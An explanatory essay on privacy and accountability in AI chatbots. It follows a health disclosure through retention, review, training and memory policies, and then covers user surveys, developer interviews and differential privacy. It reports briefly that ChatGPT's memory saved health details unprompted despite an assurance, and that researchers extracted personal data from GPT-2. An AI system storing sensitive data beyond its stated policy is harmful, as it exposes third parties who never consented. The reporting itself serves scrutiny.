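# Privacy and accountability in AI: what users, developers, companies and regulators think, and why stated principles often fail to shape practice

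## What privacy, accountability and the gap between principles and practice mean

Privacy and accountability are two of the most common promises in the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Privacy concerns what happens to information about people, while accountability concerns who must answer for what happens, and to whom. Since about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies have promised both in dozens of sets of principles. But the people who use, build, sell and regulate AI systems mean different things by the two words, and daily practice often falls short of what any of them mean. Much of the evidence concerns chatbots, programs that answer typed messages in ordinary language, because that is where most people now give personal information to an AI system.

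### One message and where it goes

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her partner has just been diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. She gives his first name, his age and the drug his neurologist has proposed, and asks what the next year will be like. Her message then travels further than she probably expects, by a route that varies between companies.

OpenAI and Google store the conversations people have with their chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), ChatGPT conversations stay in the account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then removes them within 30 days, unless it has a legal, security or anti-fraud reason to keep them longer. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

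Software also screens conversations for abuse, though a question about multiple sclerosis would presumably seldom be flagged. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation with its chatbot, Claude, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, according to its page *How long do you store my data?*

Google has human reviewers, some of them working for contractors, read some Gemini chats and suggest better answers. It unlinks a chat from the user's account before sending it to a contractor, but that step alone would not remove a name the user typed. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user has deleted her own copy. Users can turn off review for product improvement, but not for safety.

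The company may also train later models on the message. OpenAI may use personal chats this way unless the user opts out. Under its *Health privacy policy*, OpenAI does not train its foundation models on records that a user syncs from a health account, but it may still use conversations that refer to those records, depending on the user's settings. If a user allows Anthropic to train on their chats, the company may keep them for up to five years, with the details that link them to a person removed. If the user later withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using the chats for future training but does not change the models it has already trained.

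ChatGPT also has a memory feature that saves short notes about the user and draws on them in later conversations. A note might read "User's partner has multiple sclerosis". Deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the note, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, the researcher Kiran Garimella examined 12,112 such notes from 766 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. About 5.8% of the notes identified someone other than the user, such as a child, spouse, former partner or colleague. The figure is approximate because an AI model labelled the notes, and Garimella calls the work a first pass.

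Finally, a court or the police may obtain the message. HIPAA, the US law on health records, would require a doctor who knew the diagnosis to keep it confidential. Chatbot conversations have no such protection and courts can subpoena them, as *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as a source of mental health support, points out. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US police get the content of chats only with a valid warrant or its equivalent, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The company notifies the user beforehand unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Its general privacy policy lets it share data more widely within the law, including when it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms.

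The partner did not agree to any of this. He may have no account, and if he has one, its settings do not apply to her chats. She received the privacy notice, and she would also receive notice of a police request. People in his position have no way to know that a memory note about them exists, as Garimella observes, so they cannot ask to have it deleted.

### How else AI systems come to hold personal data

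Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, and a company may well hold some about the partner before anyone mentions him. Developers train chatbots on huge amounts of text from the public web. OpenAI accepts in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) that this text "may incidentally include personal information". It says it filters out sites that aggregate such information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, it relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent. If he once described his symptoms on an open patients' forum, that post could be in the training text.

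The finished model may still contain the post, since models can memorise parts of their training text and reproduce them. OpenAI says that its models keep no copies of training data, because training only adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, a little at a time. That is a fair account of the mechanism, but it does not rule out memorisation. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses.

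Inference can reveal facts that nobody stated. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum (2019) retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later, a party guest greets the priest and mentions having been that first person. Anyone who heard both remarks can infer that the guest confessed to murder, though neither speaker said so. Large-scale data analysis combines information in the same way across millions of records. If the woman left out the diagnosis and asked only about the drug, numb hands and stairlifts, the diagnosis would still be easy to infer.

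Details that are harmless on their own can identify a person when combined. Garimella describes a user from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at a named firm and whose wife, also named, is expecting a second child. Two searches on a professional networking site would probably find the family. Among the 577 users with at least three saved notes, AI labelling rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk.

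### Privacy as control and privacy as appropriate flow

What went wrong for the partner, if anything did, depends on what privacy is. One common view is that people have privacy so long as they control who gets their data. Companies build their products around this idea. OpenAI tells users "You're in control of your data" in *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, which also describes the settings for export, deletion and training. The legal counterpart of this view is notice and consent, in which a company publishes its practices and the user's agreement makes them acceptable. The view has considerable merit, because people differ in what they mind sharing, and a setting lets each of them act on their own preference without a regulator having to guess it.

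It fits the diagnosis badly, because the woman controls the settings for data that describe him. To have control, users must also be able to see what a company has stored. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five AI assistants, compared the memory that users can inspect with what the assistants revealed under questioning. The visible lists showed 39.8% of the personal details in the test for ChatGPT, 38.6% for the companion app Replika and 25.3% for Claude. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot showed none. The assistants revealed more when asked about specific details.

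Nissenbaum starts from a different place. In her theory, contextual integrity, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate when it follows the legitimate norms of its setting, such as medicine, education or friendship. Secrecy is not the aim: most patients want their family doctor to write to the neurologist. A complete norm specifies five parameters. They are the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. "In confidence", "with consent" and "by warrant" are all transmission principles. Here is the diagnosis as it moves:

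| Parameter | He tells her | She tells the chatbot | The company reuses the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The partner | The partner | The partner |
| Sender | The partner | The woman | The company |
| Recipient | The woman | The company | A reviewer, a contractor or a court |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis, name, age, drug | The same, perhaps without account details |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | Under terms that she accepted | Company policy, her settings or a legal order |

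Consent is one possible transmission principle here, and the consent in question is hers. Someone who sees privacy as control over information would point out that the user accepted the terms. On Nissenbaum's account, four of the five rows have changed by the time the message reaches the company, and the loss of confidentiality matters most.

A practice that breaches a norm may still be justified, though. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms but lets a new practice replace them after weighing the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. The woman gets help at an hour when no nurse would pick up the phone, and he benefits from that too. But Nissenbaum also notes that patients who fear for their medical information may lie to doctors or avoid them. By the same reasoning, a man who learned that what he confides at home ends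 up in a company's files might confide less. One could reasonably approve of the chatbot answering her question but object to a contractor reading it.

Nissenbaum herself raises the objection that long-standing norms may simply be the ones that suit the powerful. Her theory's five parameters also do not capture a change of purpose when the recipient stays the same, as when a company receives a message in order to answer it and later trains a model on it. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add a parameter for use, and she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded".

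### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

If the diagnosis reaches the partner's employer, somebody ought to answer for it. The definition of accountability that fits best here comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. On his account, one party (the actor) must explain its conduct to another (the forum) and defend it. The forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose any. They can be informal, such as a ruined reputation.

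A European data protection authority's investigation of a chatbot company meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because the company must explain itself, the authority can question it and rule, and a fine may follow. A published privacy policy does not meet the definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, since those judging an actor need information. He also excludes consultation, because it takes place before a decision and accountability comes afterwards.

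Responsibility is a looser term, and French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" as distinct from it, which probably complicates international drafting. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality we praise in people and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call them to account. An engineer who worries about the partner's data and speaks up in a meeting shows the virtue, but the mechanism exists only if someone can demand an explanation and act on it. Even a well-built mechanism may do little for the partner, because he would have to know about the message before he could complain.

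### Where the principles came from

Privacy principles are older than AI principles. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, worried about computerised records, drew up a code of fair information practices. The committee wanted a fairer balance of power between the owners of record systems and the people in the records. Nissenbaum nevertheless judges the code largely procedural, because it gives data collectors steps to follow but does little to define which uses are acceptable. Notice and consent is procedural in the same way.

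AI guidelines multiplied after 2016. In *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), an interview at Harvard University, the researcher Jessica Fjeld recalled that in early 2018 "they were coming in waves." She and her colleagues at the Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent documents from governments, companies and other bodies. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97% of them, fairness in 100% and human oversight in 69%, according to the summary in *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025). The same summary reports that Attard-Frost and colleagues reviewed 47 guidelines and found accountability in only 20. The two teams chose different documents, and they may well have counted different things as accountability, since the word has many meanings. So the 97% shows near-unanimity among prominent documents on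 the theme of accountability, but much less agreement on any particular duty.

### Three gaps that share a name

People use "the gap between principles and practice" for at least three different shortfalls, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

One gap is between what users say about privacy and what they do, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In a 2025 survey study, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, participants on average did not believe that their chats would stay private, yet many had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

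Another gap lies between a principle and the code. An engineer told to respect privacy must still decide whether a memory feature saves health details by default, which the principle doesn't specify. In *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI*, Gupta (2021) summarizes work by Schiff and colleagues and notes that corporate commitments are often vague and come without practical guidance. Interview and survey research by Vakkuri and colleagues, reviewed by Baldwin and colleagues, suggests that developers tend to treat AI features like any other software function, and that ethics guidelines have little effect on their work.

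The remaining gap is between a company's stated policy and its conduct. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it said it had taken steps to steer the chatbot away from "proactively remembering sensitive information", including health details, unless the user asked. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) quotes the statement, and OpenAI repeated the assurance in *Your Year with ChatGPT*. Dash and colleagues' *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) later examined the saved memories of 80 users and found that 35% of the users had health information in theirs. Some of them may have asked ChatGPT to save it, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy in ChatGPT, found that the system had saved over 95% of entries of all kinds without an explicit request.

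A note about the partner's multiple sclerosis could belong to any of the three. The woman may have typed the diagnosis despite her misgivings. OpenAI may have tried and failed to train the model to leave health details out, which is a shortfall between principle and code. Or the company may have known that such notes were accumulating and left its assurance in place, which would be a shortfall between policy and conduct. Telling the last two apart would take evidence of what people inside the company knew, not just counts of saved notes. OpenAI now tells users that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it", which is accurate but a much weaker assurance.

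## Users say they are worried and have little control

The woman who typed her partner's diagnosis into a chatbot had fairly good reasons for doing so. She wanted an answer that evening and got one. She suspected that the company would keep the message and disliked the idea, but she could not remove a clause from the terms of service or offer to pay more for a shorter retention period. She could accept the terms, change a setting or two if she found them, or not use the chatbot.

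Many users would recognise her position. They say the tools are useful, the risk is real, and nobody offered them terms they could negotiate. Surveys provide fairly strong evidence that users find the tools useful and worry about the risk. Lack of control is harder to measure, because many users do not know which controls they have, and a good number misunderstand what those controls do.

### Use and worry side by side

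*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation. Of these adults, 49% use chatbots and 24% use them at least once a day. Among the users, 61% think that chatbots make them more productive, 42% use them for medical advice and 20% use them for emotional support.

Pew also asked all the adults how the growing use of AI would affect the security of their personal information. Some 71% expect it to become less secure, 3% expect it to become more secure, 10% expect little difference and 16% are unsure. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, a larger share than in any older group, yet 48% of them expect AI to be bad for society and only 14% expect it to be good.

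Two-thirds of people (67%) have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, distrust of the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, probably more because of who held office than because of anything regulators did. Distrust of companies was 59% in both years.

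Pew recruits its panel by sampling home addresses at random, so the figures should describe US adults to within about 1.6 points. The main doubt is whether people who refuse differ from those who take part. The cumulative response rate is 3%, and weighting corrects only for differences that Pew can measure. The question about security is also very broad. Someone who answered "less secure" may have been thinking of a chatbot company's files, or of criminals using AI to write better scams.

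Many people say they avoid chatbots partly because of privacy concerns. Among the 51% of US adults who don't use chatbots, 54% say concern about how their personal information will be used is a major reason, and another 24% say it is a minor one. More than a quarter of all US adults, then, don't use chatbots and cite privacy as a major reason. But respondents could give several reasons, and the most common was lack of interest, which 60% called a major reason. Some people who cited privacy may also have no interest in chatbots, so we can't tell from these answers how many would start using them if privacy practices improved.

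Many regular chatbot users in the UK also do not know what control they have over their data. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) screened 3,270 UK adults, who closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and then questioned 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 54% did not know that companies could use their chats to improve a model, 77% were unsure whether they could opt out, and only 14% knew that they could. The survey took place in June and July 2024, so awareness may well have risen since.

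Many of the British users said they were careful. Of those who used chatbots in their free time, 37% said they entered nothing sensitive and another 13% always edited sensitive details out, though 26% never edited them out. Few reported entering passwords, passport numbers or bank details. But Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who asks a chatbot for help with depression may not think of the question as sensitive information. If so, more people disclose sensitive information than the survey suggests.

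### What would make sharing acceptable

Nearly everyone says they care about privacy, so researchers learn more by varying the details of a case and seeing which ones change people's judgement. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots), Sarah Tran and colleagues did this with 300 US adults who use ChatGPT. The sample had higher proportions of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population.

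When asked directly, about 82% of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Overall, they considered chats more sensitive than emails and social media posts, less sensitive than phone calls and texts, and about as sensitive as browsing history. Their average agreement that chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health, another example of the privacy paradox.

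The participants also rated how willing they would be to give a chatbot access to more of their data in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. Average willingness out of 100 was 25 for email, 27 for the contents of their devices, 37 for search history and 61 for chat history. They leaned towards trading data that the chatbot company already holds and against giving it access to anything new.

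Each participant then read 30 short scenarios in which someone shares the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in seven details: who receives the conversations, in which country, for what purpose, which conversations are shared, whether the participant was asked or told, whether the chats were anonymised, and whether identifying details were removed. A computer chose each detail at random from a fixed list, allowing 10,080 different scenarios. One participant might read that her health conversations had gone to an insurance company in the European Union to personalise advertising, that she had been informed, and that her identifying details were still there. Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100, once for how appropriate the sharing was and once for how much it concerned them, which gave 9,000 ratings of each kind.

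Random filling is what makes the method work. Scenarios that mention a hospital and scenarios that mention an insurer differ, on average, in nothing else, so a gap between their average ratings must come from the recipient. Tran and colleagues estimated all the gaps at once with a linear mixed model, which has roughly this form:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_{ijk} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

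Here $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of scenario $j$, and $x_{ijk}$ is 1 if phrase $k$ appears in the scenario and 0 if not. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the effect of that phrase on the rating. The term $u_i$ accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others overall, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. The baseline $\beta_0$ is the expected rating of a reference scenario in which a US hospital receives all of someone's chats to improve people's experience of AI, after asking for consent, with the chats anonymised and identifying details removed.

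| Scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scenario | 41.4 | 62.4 |
| Person not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Person informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 (not detectable) | +0.2 (not detectable) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Chats not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (borderline) |
| Big technology company, instead of a hospital | +1.3 (not detectable) | +0.2 (not detectable) |
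| Training AI models, instead of improving users' experience | −0.4 (not detectable) | +0.5 (not detectable) |
| Health conversations only, instead of all conversations | −0.4 (not detectable) | +1.3 (not detectable) |

Consent and the removal of identifying details changed people's judgements only slightly. The average rating for the appropriateness of sharing was about 41 with every protection in the table and about 34 with none. Both are below the neutral point of 50, so participants on average judged sharing inappropriate even with all the protections.

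Participants minded not being told, but the figures do not show that they preferred being asked for consent to simply being informed. The gap between the two was less than half a point, and the margin of error allows for a preference of at most about two points for being asked. Some participants may have taken "informed" to imply a chance to object.

The recipient, the country, the purpose and the type of conversation had no detectable effect. The estimated effect of the recipient being a big technology company instead of a hospital is +1.3 points (standard error 1.07), so the data are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about −0.8 to +3.4. A ten-point gap is very unlikely under these conditions, but a gap as large as the one for identifying details is entirely possible. Tran and colleagues think their analysis is more likely to have missed real effects than to have reported false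 ones.

The recipient could also matter in ways the study did not detect. Every scenario sent the chats to someone else, and participants who object to any sharing may give low ratings whoever receives them. Participants reading thirty near-identical paragraphs may start to skim. The model estimates one average effect per phrase, so if some participants trust hospitals more than technology companies and others trust them less, the differences cancel out.

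This matters for Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which treats the recipient and the type of information as part of any privacy norm. If people did not care whether a hospital or an insurer read their chats, the theory would describe their norms badly. The experiment doesn't establish that they don't care, but it suggests that transmission principles, the terms on which information is shared, matter to people even in a brief hypothetical.

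A British survey suggests that purpose may matter to people once they can see the consequences. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) showed ten short scenarios to 211 UK adults who used chatbots at least monthly. When a company used chats to train its models, 74% were unconcerned or only slightly concerned. When a company analysed someone's budgeting questions and sold predictions that affected the person's credit score, 59% were quite or very concerned. The scenarios differ in several respects, so they can't isolate the effect of purpose as a randomised design can. But the difference is far larger than any in the American experiment, most likely because the credit-score scenario described a harm while the American paragraphs only named a purpose.

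### Mistaken pictures of the technology

Consent means little if users misunderstand what they are agreeing to. Malki and colleagues showed people mock-ups of the settings screens in popular chatbots and asked what would happen if a user turned off the use of chats for training. 54% correctly answered that the company would stop using the person's data in future, but that whatever the model had already learned would stay. Another 36% thought that opting out would also remove what the model had learned, and 10% thought that the company would keep using the data anyway.

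Users had similar misconceptions about deletion. About three-quarters (76%) expected a deleted chat to be permanently erased immediately, but OpenAI allows itself 30 days. Fewer (43%) expected the patterns learned from their chats to leave the model within days, but those patterns stay. Researchers cannot yet make "unlearning", the removal of particular data from a trained model, work reliably at scale. These errors make the controls seem more effective than they are. A user who believes that deleting a chat also removes what the model learned from it may share information freely and plan to delete it later.

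The results of the two British surveys seem to conflict on how many people know that companies train on chats. The figure was 36% in Grosse and Ebert's survey, while 76% of people in the survey by Malki and colleagues had heard of the practice. The later questionnaire opened with a short definition of model training, which may have made people with only a vague idea of it feel that they knew about it. Malki and colleagues also suspect that people took "training" to mean improving the app in some general way. People can know the word without knowing that a model can memorise a sentence and repeat it.

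Memory features confuse people differently. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly students in their early twenties, about memory in ChatGPT. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that the software looks up stored text and adds it to the conversation before the model answers.) They found four pictures of how memory works:

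- Some thought that memory lasts only as long as one conversation. People who believe this open a new chat to make the system forget, which does not clear notes saved across conversations.
- Others thought that memory feeds everything into the model's general training, so that a private remark might surface in a stranger's chat. They had merged two separate processes, though since companies may also train on chats, the worry itself is reasonable.
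- A more technical group thought that the system picks out and stores important points. One participant described it extracting what it needs and putting it in a separate "memory", which is close to how ChatGPT's saved notes work.
- Several simply didn't know. One of them, an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

If engineering students get this wrong, older and less technical users are unlikely to do better. But the same participants could say exactly what they liked about memory. One valued not having to re-enter everything for each part of a long assignment, and another imagined the closeness of talking to someone who knows you. Users can see these benefits in the next reply, but they can't see their data being stored.

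Users' most consequential mistakes may be about the law. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Seven wrongly believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected what they typed. One of them had signed confidentiality papers with every therapist and assumed that the terms she had clicked through included the equivalent. Seventeen had only a vague notion of what the company did with their data, and 13 never read privacy policies. The sample is too small to show how common such beliefs are among users in general, but it shows that they occur among people who have a great deal to lose and confide in a chatbot as they would in a clinician.

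Several participants took precautions. One asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a 65-year-old character in a book, and another left out names and exact dates. Whether such precautions work depends on what a model can infer from the remaining details, and people are bad at judging that. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 US adults read short texts, each of which allowed a model to infer one fact about the writer, such as age, location or occupation. PII is personally identifiable information, such as a name or phone number. Participants were only slightly better than chance at guessing which fact a model could infer. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped a model from inferring the fact again.

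Paraphrasing was the most popular approach and the least effective, because rewording usually leaves the clue in place. Making a detail more general or more ambiguous worked better, and ChatGPT's rewrites were more effective than the participants'. The texts were synthetic online comments, picked because they contained a usable clue, so the failure rate might be lower for ordinary chat messages. On the other hand, participants knew exactly which fact to hide. The woman asking about numb hands and stairlifts would not have known this, and might have felt safe after deleting her partner's name.

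### Choosing without much choice

Some users know the privacy risks but keep using chatbots. The 18 Americans in *Engagement-Optimized Care* relied on chatbots for emotional support, and several had lost or given up therapy because of cost, insurance or a move. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate at an online service. A chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. The paper calls continued use in these circumstances a constrained choice. These people had weighed the privacy risk against having nobody to talk to. Some participants in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews reasoned the same way, including a transgender woman in a rural area who had few therapists nearby and no friends at the time.

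Others have stopped expecting protection. Five of those 21 participants saw no point in precautions because they assumed the company would collect or sell their data anyway. One of the British users argued that even avoiding the app would not help, because "you're still hoovered up as a data point". That fairly describes the position of the partner, and of anyone whose old forum posts ended up in a training set. But another five of the 21 shared freely because they hoped their experience would improve the AI for somebody else, so a policy that treated every disclosure as reluctant would misdescribe them.

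Some controls do exist, but few people use them, which weakens the users' case. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, only 15 of 211 people (7%) had opted out of having their data used for training, though given the small sample the true figure could be from about 4% to 11%. Lack of awareness explains a good part of this, since 71% did not know they could opt out. But of the 61 people who did know, at most a quarter had done so.

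The same survey suggests why, since training was the practice that worried people least. They feared a leak, or a company selling conclusions about their health or finances, and opting out of training prevents neither. So a low opt-out rate may be decent evidence that most people don't much mind training, at least as they understand it, but it is poor evidence that they are content with how companies handle their data generally.

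Design has also made the controls harder to use. In 2023, a single switch in ChatGPT's settings controlled both training and chat history, so users who refused training also lost their history. OpenAI offered a separate form, in a help article, that let users refuse training and keep their history. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study of chatbot users, reports that all but one participant found the switch and none found the form. Its participants also worried about entering other people's data.

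Better privacy prompts at the right moment might help. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), researchers added a privacy panel to a chatbot. Seven participants said afterwards that they had become more careful, and one had not realised "how much data I was feeding the chatbots". People in a privacy study are likely to report greater concern for privacy, and what they say at the end of a session may not lead to a lasting change of habit. Even so, the reaction suggests that users had not already considered and accepted giving up their data in exchange for the service.

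Users place responsibility for protecting privacy on themselves as well as on companies. When Malki and colleagues asked for solutions, 67 people suggested something individuals could do, mostly sharing less. Another common answer, from 47 people, was clearer information, education or accountability from developers, and 37 proposed design changes, such as easier settings and warnings before a sensitive message is sent. In the mental health interviews, six of the 21 participants held users chiefly responsible for protecting their data, while eleven named the companies that make the chatbots, because they are closest to the technology and the data.

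## Developers say privacy is hard to build and largely decided by others

Engineers inside those companies often say they don't control what happens to the data either. An engineer might have to decide whether a chatbot's memory feature saves health details. If it discards them all, it will forget the nut allergy that a user wanted it to remember. She knows of training methods that make a model less likely to repeat personal data, but they also make it worse at other things, and her manager will judge her on quality and on meeting the release date. Lawyers wrote the terms of service, and a product manager chose the default setting. She can object, but the launch doesn't depend on her agreement.

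The developers' strongest case is that they care about privacy, but nobody has told them precisely what it requires, the best protections have real drawbacks, and other people decide whether to accept those drawbacks. Nearly all the evidence comes from interviews and surveys in which developers describe their own work. This is good evidence of how they see their job, but weaker evidence of what they would build without these obstacles.

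### Little agreement on which risks matter most

For *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers between June and August 2024. All but one worked in Europe, across 12 countries. Fourteen worked directly on AI systems, and the other eleven built AI features into other products. Google paid for part of the research, and three of the six authors work there.

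The interviewers asked each developer to rank five kinds of privacy risk:

- **Data management:** training takes huge amounts of data, and collecting and storing it exposes the people it came from.
- **Memorisation and leakage:** a model repeats personal details from its training text.
- **Unintended downstream use:** a company uses people's messages, or data about how they use the product, for something else, such as profiling them or training another model.
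- **Adversarial inference and inversion:** an attacker probes a model to find out whose data went into it, or to reconstruct some of that data.
- **Misuse through harmful applications:** people use AI to do damage, for instance with deepfakes.

| Risk | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through harmful applications | 7 | 5 | 2.72 |
| Data management | 7 | 4 | 2.76 |
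| Memorisation and leakage | 7 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Unintended downstream use | 3 | 6 | 3.24 |
| Adversarial inference and inversion | 1 | 4 | 3.28 |

The 25 developers ranked the five risks in 23 different orders, out of 120 possible. Random ranking would also produce about 23 different orders on average. The average ranks are so close together that chance alone would produce a spread this large more than half the time, although the paper describes a clear top three. So the exercise gives no real sign that these developers agree on which risks come first.

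The developers ranked risks by different criteria. Five thought data management important because mishandled data causes the other problems. A senior privacy engineer ranked it last because companies already know how to do it. These views are compatible, since the five were considering how much harm a risk does and the engineer how much work remains. Others ranked a risk lower if an attacker would need unusual skill, or higher if the harm would happen by accident, and a few had a recent incident in mind.

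The wording probably added to the confusion. The ranking form asked which risk was "most urgent to address / most harmful", which is two questions, and the interviewers deliberately did not specify whether the harm was to users, developers or businesses. Many people who ranked misuse highly were also thinking of fake news and propaganda, which are only partly privacy problems.

The woman's message about her partner falls mainly under unintended downstream use. Only three developers ranked that risk first, and it received the fewest comments of the five risks.

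Developers also complained that nobody in authority had given them an order of priorities. One company head said "clear direction and clear advice" were missing. Fourteen of the 25 wanted better regulations, standards or guidelines, and eleven wanted better tools for finding and testing privacy risks.

### Protective methods that developers know but rarely use

Klymenko's team also showed the developers 19 protective methods and asked which they had heard of, considered or used. Most participants knew of most of the methods, but few used anything beyond basic measures such as cleaning data and removing names. Seven of the 25 named this kind of data cleaning as the most effective protection. Others pointed out that software struggles to recognise personal information in free text.

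*Privacy in ERP Systems* (2026), a study of business software, cites earlier research in which developers often thought that anonymising data did more for privacy than laws did. They were also more willing than users to give up privacy for better functionality. Users seem to value anonymisation less, since it barely changed how the 300 American ChatGPT users judged the sharing of their chats.

More powerful methods exist, and the one that developers in the interviews admired most was differential privacy. One of them called it the "gold standard". Its aim is that nobody who studies the result of a computation can tell with any confidence whether a particular person's data went into it. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for any set of possible results $S$,

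$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $D$ might be a training set that includes the partner's old forum post about his symptoms, and $D'$ the same set without it. $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much the post can change the odds of any result, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 3$, including the post can make a result at most about 20 times more likely, ignoring $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit is nearly 3,000 times, though real attackers usually learn far less than that allows.

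To train a language model this way, engineers change the basic training step. Normally the software works out how each text in a batch would adjust the model's parameters, then applies the average adjustment. The private version first shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, so that no single text can have a large effect. It then adds enough random noise to hide an adjustment of that size, and keeps a running total of the privacy lost over all the steps. The forum post still contributes a little to what the model learns about multiple sclerosis in general, but the model is very unlikely to be able to repeat it.

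But the noise also hides things the model ought to learn. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary and private versions of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on more specialised data. It tests two small models of about a billion parameters on sorting news stories into four topics and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

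| Model and task | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, news topics | 90.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, sentence pairs | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
| VaultGemma-1B, news topics | 90.7% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| VaultGemma-1B, sentence pairs | 59.9% | 37.7% | 36.3% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the news task and 33% on the sentence pairs, so private training left VaultGemma barely better than chance at the harder task. Weakening the guarantee from $\varepsilon = 3$ to $\varepsilon = 8$ recovered only one or two percentage points, so an engineer can't make the product usable by accepting slightly less privacy, at least at this scale. Larger training sets generally reduce the loss of accuracy, because the noise matters less when more texts contribute to each step.

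VaultGemma is Google's attempt to use the method from the start of training. The paper that introduced it, *VaultGemma* (2025), described it as the largest model with public parameters trained in this way. Google detected no memorisation, so the method worked as intended. But the model performed less well than models trained without the protection, which supports developers' view that privacy reduces performance.

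Engineers must also choose the settings, and *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025) notes that there are no agreed norms for this. One setting is the unit of protection. If the unit is a single post, the guarantee for a man who wrote forty posts about his illness is much weaker than it sounds. Badly chosen settings can amount to what the paper calls "privacy theater". Even with a large team of experts, the US Census Bureau needed more than five years to apply differential privacy to a nationwide dataset of seven questions.

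*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) is more positive. It describes substantial adoption of differential privacy over the past decade and catalogues 21 deployments for other practitioners to learn from. This account and Klymenko's could both be true if most of the adoption is by large, well-funded organisations, while small companies like those where many of Klymenko's interviewees worked still find differential privacy hard to use.

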